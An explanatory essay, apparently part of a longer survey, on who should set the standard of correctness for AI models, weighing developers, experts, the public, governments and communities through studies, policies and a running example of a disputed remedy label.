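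In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the direction of moral change from history. They trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using 38 gigabytes of historical text, and treated them as stand-ins for the people of each period. Another model then learned from the stand-ins' preferences century by century. It had three tasks: to follow their values as they changed, to predict later values, and to influence the stand-ins without holding back their development. The researchers compared ordinary training, repeated for each century, with methods that projected the trend in preferences forward.

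Projecting the trend had no consistent advantage over repeated training. On the prediction task, where higher scores are better, repeated training scored 31.7 with direct preference optimization, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. With the older approach of training a reward model first, repeated training scored 23.3 and forecasting scored 29.5.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins had limited success in reflecting historical values. The texts were almost entirely in English, and the stand-ins were built from versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. A more basic problem is that the prediction task rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of progress, but this measure would still count a century of worsening values as progress.

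A developer could also make the standard easy to revise rather than try to predict the future. Leibo and colleagues recommend "continual adaptation", in which a model keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its first training. Revising an answer key may not take much work. In the invented case, rechecking a random fifth of the answers each year and correcting the wrong ones would keep the share of wrong answers below 14 per cent for as long as the key was in use. Starting with the answers most likely to have changed would keep that share lower still.

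A standard that is easy to correct is also easy to manipulate. A company that sells a remedy could lobby for a looser definition of "verified", and a developer who relies on users' approval may be relying on opinions those users got from the model. Leibo and colleagues propose that feedback should come through many separate channels that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This is a goal for designers, and their essay doesn't demonstrate a system that achieves it.

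A developer can reduce the risk by requiring one justification for changing the remedy's label and another for changing the standard. New evidence about patients could change the label immediately, because the existing standard already defines what evidence counts. Anyone who wants to change the standard should have to show that the new one would serve patients better, for example because the old one kept rejecting remedies that later proved effective. A rise in the number of users who believe in the remedy would justify neither change, since the model may have taught them to.

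## Who may set the standard

A developer who demands a good reason before changing the remedy's label still needs somebody to judge whether the reason is good. Whoever judges evidence best is the natural candidate, but that ability alone doesn't give them authority over people who disagree. A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but she still can't operate if the patient refuses. An elected government has the authority to decide which treatments public insurance covers, even if it funds a useless one. Deciding which standard is most accurate therefore doesn't settle who may impose one on people who reject it.

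The authority to set a model's standard of correctness matters more when people can't easily avoid its answers, for example because an insurer uses the model to refuse claims, or because most people in a country ask the same few models about their health. A chatbot may not impose anything on people who can easily look elsewhere. A textbook author doesn't hold a vote before calling a remedy unproven, and her readers can buy another book.

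### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave an influential argument about authority in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). It runs roughly like this:

1. People who reason carefully still hold different beliefs about what is right, and evidence and argument probably won't bring them together.
2. So even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it.
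3. If she built it into a powerful technology anyway, she would impose her values on people who reasonably reject them, and this could become a form of domination.
4. So developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

Reasonable people disagree about moral and religious questions, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. He thought they could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which they agree on principles for a particular purpose while having different reasons for endorsing them. One person might support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they tend to reduce suffering.

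Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for AI, but he sees a trade-off between support and guidance. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but not on what the principles require. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa and South and Central America contributed little to them.

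His other two routes are Rawls's veil of ignorance and democratic procedures such as voting. Behind the veil, people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Unlike a good argument for a principle, a vote can show that people have actually endorsed it. Gabriel thinks systems that operate nationally or internationally may need this kind of endorsement, but less powerful ones may not.

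The argument depends on the premise that people are free and equal, so it isn't neutral between all moral views. Someone who believes that her scripture should govern public life has no obvious reason to put fairness above what she takes to be the truth. Gabriel would also allow limits on oppressive practices even where they are popular. The principles he wants therefore rest on moral commitments of their own. If more people share these principles than share a complete moral theory, that is an advantage, but only one of degree.

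In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticize two common goals for AI, following the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when several people have a stake in what a system does, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They say developers should instead align AI with principles that fair processes produce.

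People who disagree about the remedy may also disagree about whether doctors, patients or everyone should vote on it, and putting that question to a vote would again require deciding who votes. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares democratic choice with deference to experts on moral questions. It concludes that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually assume and that neither approach is enough alone. It proposes combining expert judgment, public participation and institutional safeguards.

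### What consent can settle

Gabriel's argument is about values. Extending it to evidence is harder, because ten people can agree on a fair procedure, follow it, and end up with a false belief about the remedy. Consent can still settle parts of the dispute:

| Part of the question | Can agreement settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the remedy relieve the condition? | No |
| How strongly do trials and records support it? | No, if objectivists are right |
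| How probable must a benefit be before the label is "verified"? | Partly, because this depends on which errors people fear |
| What does "verified" mean on the label? | Yes, provided readers know the meaning |

The threshold in the third row depends on the procedure for choosing it as well as on people's fears. Suppose a wrong "not verified" does one unit of harm to any patient. A wrong "verified" does one unit of harm to nine patients in ten, who have a mild complaint, but 20 units to the tenth, who would give up an effective drug. The formula for criminal trials, L/(L + 1), applies here too, where L is the harm of a wrong "verified" divided by the harm of a wrong "not verified". L is 1 for the nine, so they would choose 50 per cent and win a vote. Someone who didn't know which patient she was would face an average L of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, and would choose 2.9/3.9, or about 74 per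 cent. If she cared only about the patient with most to lose, as Rawls's concern for the worst-off suggests, she would choose 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

So if the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the remedy works, the vote produces "verified" and the veil of ignorance produces "not verified", although nobody disputes the evidence. Unlike trial statisticians, patients have special knowledge of how much each error would hurt, so they have a claim to help set the threshold even if they can't read a trial report.

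Rawls himself needed a shared standard of evidence. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wanted citizens who argue about basic political questions to rely on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. This standard can settle whether the earth is round, but it gives no clear answer when the science itself is disputed, and a person who rejects scientific methods hasn't consented to them. A political liberal can reply that courts, schools and hospitals can't operate without a common way of establishing facts. That is a good reason for a public institution to use one standard, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the result.

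### Developers

Developers set the standard by default, because they write the instructions and own the model. They can also point out that they answer for the product in court and that dissatisfied users may leave.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to describe the significant views on a disputed topic and to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It makes an exception for grave violations of human rights, which models should plainly call wrong. Acceptance and evidence conflict if many people believe in a remedy but the evidence for it is poor, and the developer then decides through training how much each one counts.

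In the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides, and wants it to keep its opinions on divisive questions mostly to itself. This reticence is meant for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. It should also base its confidence on the evidence when official scientific or government bodies disagree. That protects users from official mistakes, but it transfers the final judgment from those bodies to a model whose developer shaped how it weighs evidence.

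Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and those few decide which of the views in its training text it will repeat. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object to this concentration of control. They draw on Michel Foucault's view that powerful institutions shape what counts as knowledge, and that this knowledge then makes the institutions' power seem normal. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that they had aligned a model to a particular group of people that included themselves, and Anthropic has acknowledged that developers have an "outsized role" in choosing principles.

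Users' freedom to leave is a weak defense of letting a company set the standard if the main models handle a question in the same way. The defense is stronger where users can see how models differ and switch easily. Publishing a specification helps users see those differences and lets critics compare a company's promises with its models' answers. But a company can rewrite its specification without asking anyone, so publishing it doesn't give users a say in the standard.

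### Experts

Experts have the best claim to accuracy on questions they can test, but their authority to set the standard usually comes from whoever hires them. Anyone who trains or tests a model with HealthBench uses its physicians' criteria for a good medical answer, but OpenAI chose the physicians and the scoring system. The methods for recognising a good expert help only if the person choosing wants the best one.

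Capture happens when people with an interest in the result gain influence over the experts. In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. A sugar industry group had paid the Harvard scientists who wrote it, but the journal didn't yet require authors to disclose such payments, so readers didn't know. Researchers discovered the arrangement in company documents and published their findings in 2016.

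A standard can favour some interests even when every expert is honest. Large trials are expensive, and companies mostly pay for trials of products they can patent. Nobody can patent a remedy that practitioners have used for generations, so the lack of a confirming trial may mean that nobody would pay for one rather than that the remedy doesn't work. The six raters who accept only trials treat both cases as "not verified", which is accurate by their standard. But a model that turns "not verified" into "it doesn't work" would penalise the remedy for lacking a sponsor. Public funding for a trial would address this problem better than a looser standard.

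Experts can also define a concept so precisely that it no longer means what other people mean by it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by level of violence. Their careful definitions produced high agreement between raters but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend training a model on users' own judgments where users need to agree with its decisions, such as decisions about what counts as toxic. This suits words whose meaning depends on ordinary use, but would be poor advice for deciding whether a drug works.

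### The public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known experiment in public rule-writing. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the rules with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They left out proposals that divided the participants, such as putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

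Peter and Devlin point out that the public constitution overlapped only partly with Anthropic's own, yet the company adopted just one of the public's principles for its later models. They place the exercise at the "consultative" end of participation, because people gave their opinions but the company made the decision. They also report the harsher criticism that public input of this kind gives large companies political legitimacy without reducing their control.

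OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, and reported that the two mostly agreed. It then examined the disagreements, changed the Spec in response to some, and deferred or rejected other proposals. This exercise influenced the company's rules more directly than the 2023 experiment did, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change.

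A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a population's opinion to within about three percentage points. But such an estimate gives nobody a mandate to set the standard, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. For the result to carry a mandate, the people affected would need to know in advance that it would bind the company.

Abstract rules also don't settle disputes about evidence, since all ten raters would vote for "the AI should tell the truth". *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail when reasonable people disagree about morality, because none of them gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct or enough legitimacy to impose it. This criticism matters most where a system has to act, for instance by removing a post,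 and is less damaging where the model doesn't have to give a verdict.

### Governments

Governments can claim an authority that companies lack, at least where voters can remove those in office. They can also use that authority to protect themselves from inconvenient facts.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the language models that American federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking", which includes scientific inquiry, historical accuracy and openness about uncertainty. It also requires "ideological neutrality", under which developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts, request documentation from vendors, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had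 until March 2026 to update their procedures.

The order covers only the models the government buys, although a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. The order's description of truth-seeking would suit most of the ten raters. Its description of neutrality is more contentious, because it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. A government that decides which views count as ideology takes a side in some of the disputes on which it demands neutrality.

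China's national standard on the security of data labelling for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, sets requirements for training raters, writing their instructions and checking their labels. A companion standard on the security of generative AI services lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Both are formally recommendations, but companies have a strong reason to follow them because regulators review public chatbots before release. Raters under these rules can be careful, well trained and consistent while applying a political standard they had no part in choosing.

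Governments have also had to rule on cases much like the remedy. A 2004 European Union directive lets companies register a herbal medicine without clinical trials if it is safe, plausibly effective, and has been in use for at least 30 years, normally including 15 in the EU. The label must state that the approved use is based exclusively on long-standing use. Regulators thus accept both clinical trials and long-standing use as evidence without treating them as equal, and shoppers can see which kind a product has. A chatbot could likewise accept both kinds and tell users which one supports a remedy.

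### Communities

If no single authority has a good claim to set everyone's standard, perhaps different groups should set their own. Leibo and colleagues recommend that communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Under what they call polycentric governance, users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each control part of a system's behaviour. The company that makes the underlying model would keep basic safety rules in place, and others would adapt the rest.

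They argue, partly on practical grounds, that a model that has to suit every setting will be as bland as the strictest one requires, so an assistant for comedy writers ends up sounding like one for technical support. They also argue that societies hold together without agreeing on values because people accept procedures. A person who loses in court may obey a ruling she thinks is wrong if she regards the process as valid.

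Peter and Devlin are more selective about where communities should have control. For video game characters, they want the groups depicted to train small add-ons to a shared model, license them to game studios and keep the right to withdraw them. People who dislike their group's version could make another. They reject such control for a chatbot that advises voters, because voters might hear only from their own side if each party trained its own chatbot. They prefer that parties, citizens and independent monitors help design a system with some central oversight. Both cases are invented examples and don't test the argument.

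The contrast suggests that it matters who is harmed by a mistake. If an association of traditional practitioners runs a chatbot that openly accepts long practice as evidence, adults who consult it have chosen that standard. The case for letting the association set the standard is weaker in three situations.

A chatbot that always follows a community's standard also repeats that community's misinformation. Leibo and colleagues would let the wider society set limits, but someone still has to decide when a false answer is harmful enough to cross them, so the dispute over who has authority arises again for society as a whole.

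Communities also disagree internally. If 70 per cent of a community of 1,000 accept long practice as the standard for judging a remedy, its chatbot applies a standard that the other 300 people reject. Peter and Devlin would let them form a subgroup, which is easy in a video game but harder for a teenager whose parents and doctor all use the community's chatbot. The people who speak for a community may also be those with most to gain from its present rules, such as the practitioners who sell the remedy.

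Some decisions can't vary from group to group. People who share a water supply need one answer about whether it is safe, and a public insurer either pays for a remedy or doesn't. If an illness is contagious, a patient who relies on a useless remedy may infect people who never accepted her standard of correctness. Someone has to make such decisions for everyone, though community control can still affect how a model explains them.

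### A say over categories and evidence

A model can offer many views even if the people who hold them have no influence over it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, where a system produces diverse answers, from procedural pluralism, where the people affected have a say over its categories, its evidence, and how developers combine and revise judgments. A chatbot that reports both verdicts on the remedy achieves outcome pluralism, but not procedural pluralism if the developer never let the four raters question the definition of "verified" or argue about which records should count.

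Mushkani illustrates the problem with his own earlier projects on cities. In one, 30 community organisations helped produce 634 ideas about what makes a public space good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and participants then compared pairs of images. The researchers used majority votes to label one image in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and trained a model on the results. People favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might have meant that both images were good, that the choice involved a trade-off, or that a picture couldn't show what mattered.

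In another project, 12 people rated 60 street locations for inclusivity, and a model trained on their ratings scored about 45,000 street images. For participants, inclusivity involved acceptance and belonging. A camera can't record those, so the model's scores could shift towards measuring how attractive a street looked.

Participation can mean anything from being heard to being able to stop a decision, and Mushkani separates several rights that people often confuse. For the remedy, they would work like this:

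| Right | What the four raters could do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Argue that records are evidence, though the developer may ignore them |
| Co-design | Help to write the definition of "verified" |
| Delegated authority | Decide a fixed part of it, such as how complete records must be |
| Veto or pause | Stop the label's release under stated conditions |
| Appeal | Require a named person to answer their objection |
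| Binding review | Prevent release until a set review has finished |

Giving people more power over a label isn't always better. The six raters could also claim a veto, and then no label would appear. The company that sells the remedy is affected by the label too, and a veto would let it block an accurate one. For questions of fact, a right to appeal seems safer, because it requires the developer to consider new evidence without letting anyone overturn a result by vote. Co-design suits the choice of wording and thresholds, where people's interests should count.

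Mushkani accepts that pluralism has limits, such as when a community's categories deny other people equal standing. He wants whoever excludes a view to record what they excluded and why, who decided, and how to appeal. He also acknowledges that nobody has shown that his framework improves decisions, and that participation can become unpaid work for the communities it is meant to help.

### Reasons to keep the dissent

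The arguments about legitimacy suggest that developers should preserve disagreement out of respect for the people who disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give four reasons to think that disagreement also helps people find the truth, including on questions that have one right answer.

People with different backgrounds know different things and are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose several evaluators check a model for privacy risks, and only one knows of another dataset that an attacker could use to identify people in the model's answers. A majority vote would discard her warning.

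The main claim of standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, is that people who have fought an injustice together may also recognise it where others don't. This knowledge comes from shared reflection and effort, so belonging to a group doesn't guarantee it. A developer who adds raters from a minority without asking what they know may wrongly believe that she has gained this knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with advocacy groups and community experts instead.

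Open argument makes people give reasons. The six raters would have to explain what is wrong with the records, and the four would have an incentive to look for better records. Groups whose members disagree do better on some logic puzzles, partly because each side looks hard for flaws in the other's case.

Finally, if a developer learns that competent raters disagreed about a kind of claim, she should be less confident in a model trained on those claims, even before she knows who was right.

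These reasons don't depend on relativism. Someone who is sure that the six are right can still want the four to explain their view, because they may know something about the patients that the six don't. But the benefits depend on conditions that rating projects seldom meet. Most raters work alone and give no reasons, and discussion can produce conformity if people fear the consequences of dissent. Much of the evidence also comes from research on groups outside AI, so it's uncertain how much dissent would improve a model's answers.

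To limit the drawback, Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest showing raters opposing views only where this is likely to help, and collecting a short justification with each label. If a trial later confirmed the remedy, a developer who had collected these justifications could look for other claims that the same four had accepted for similar reasons and test those first.

A developer who records a dissenting view need not have the model give it equal space in an answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher favour a balanced presentation when the competing views are equally justified, and a proportional one when there is a justified consensus, to avoid false balance. Someone has to judge whether the consensus is justified, and a developer who has kept the raters' reasons can at least show users, critics and regulators the basis for that judgment.
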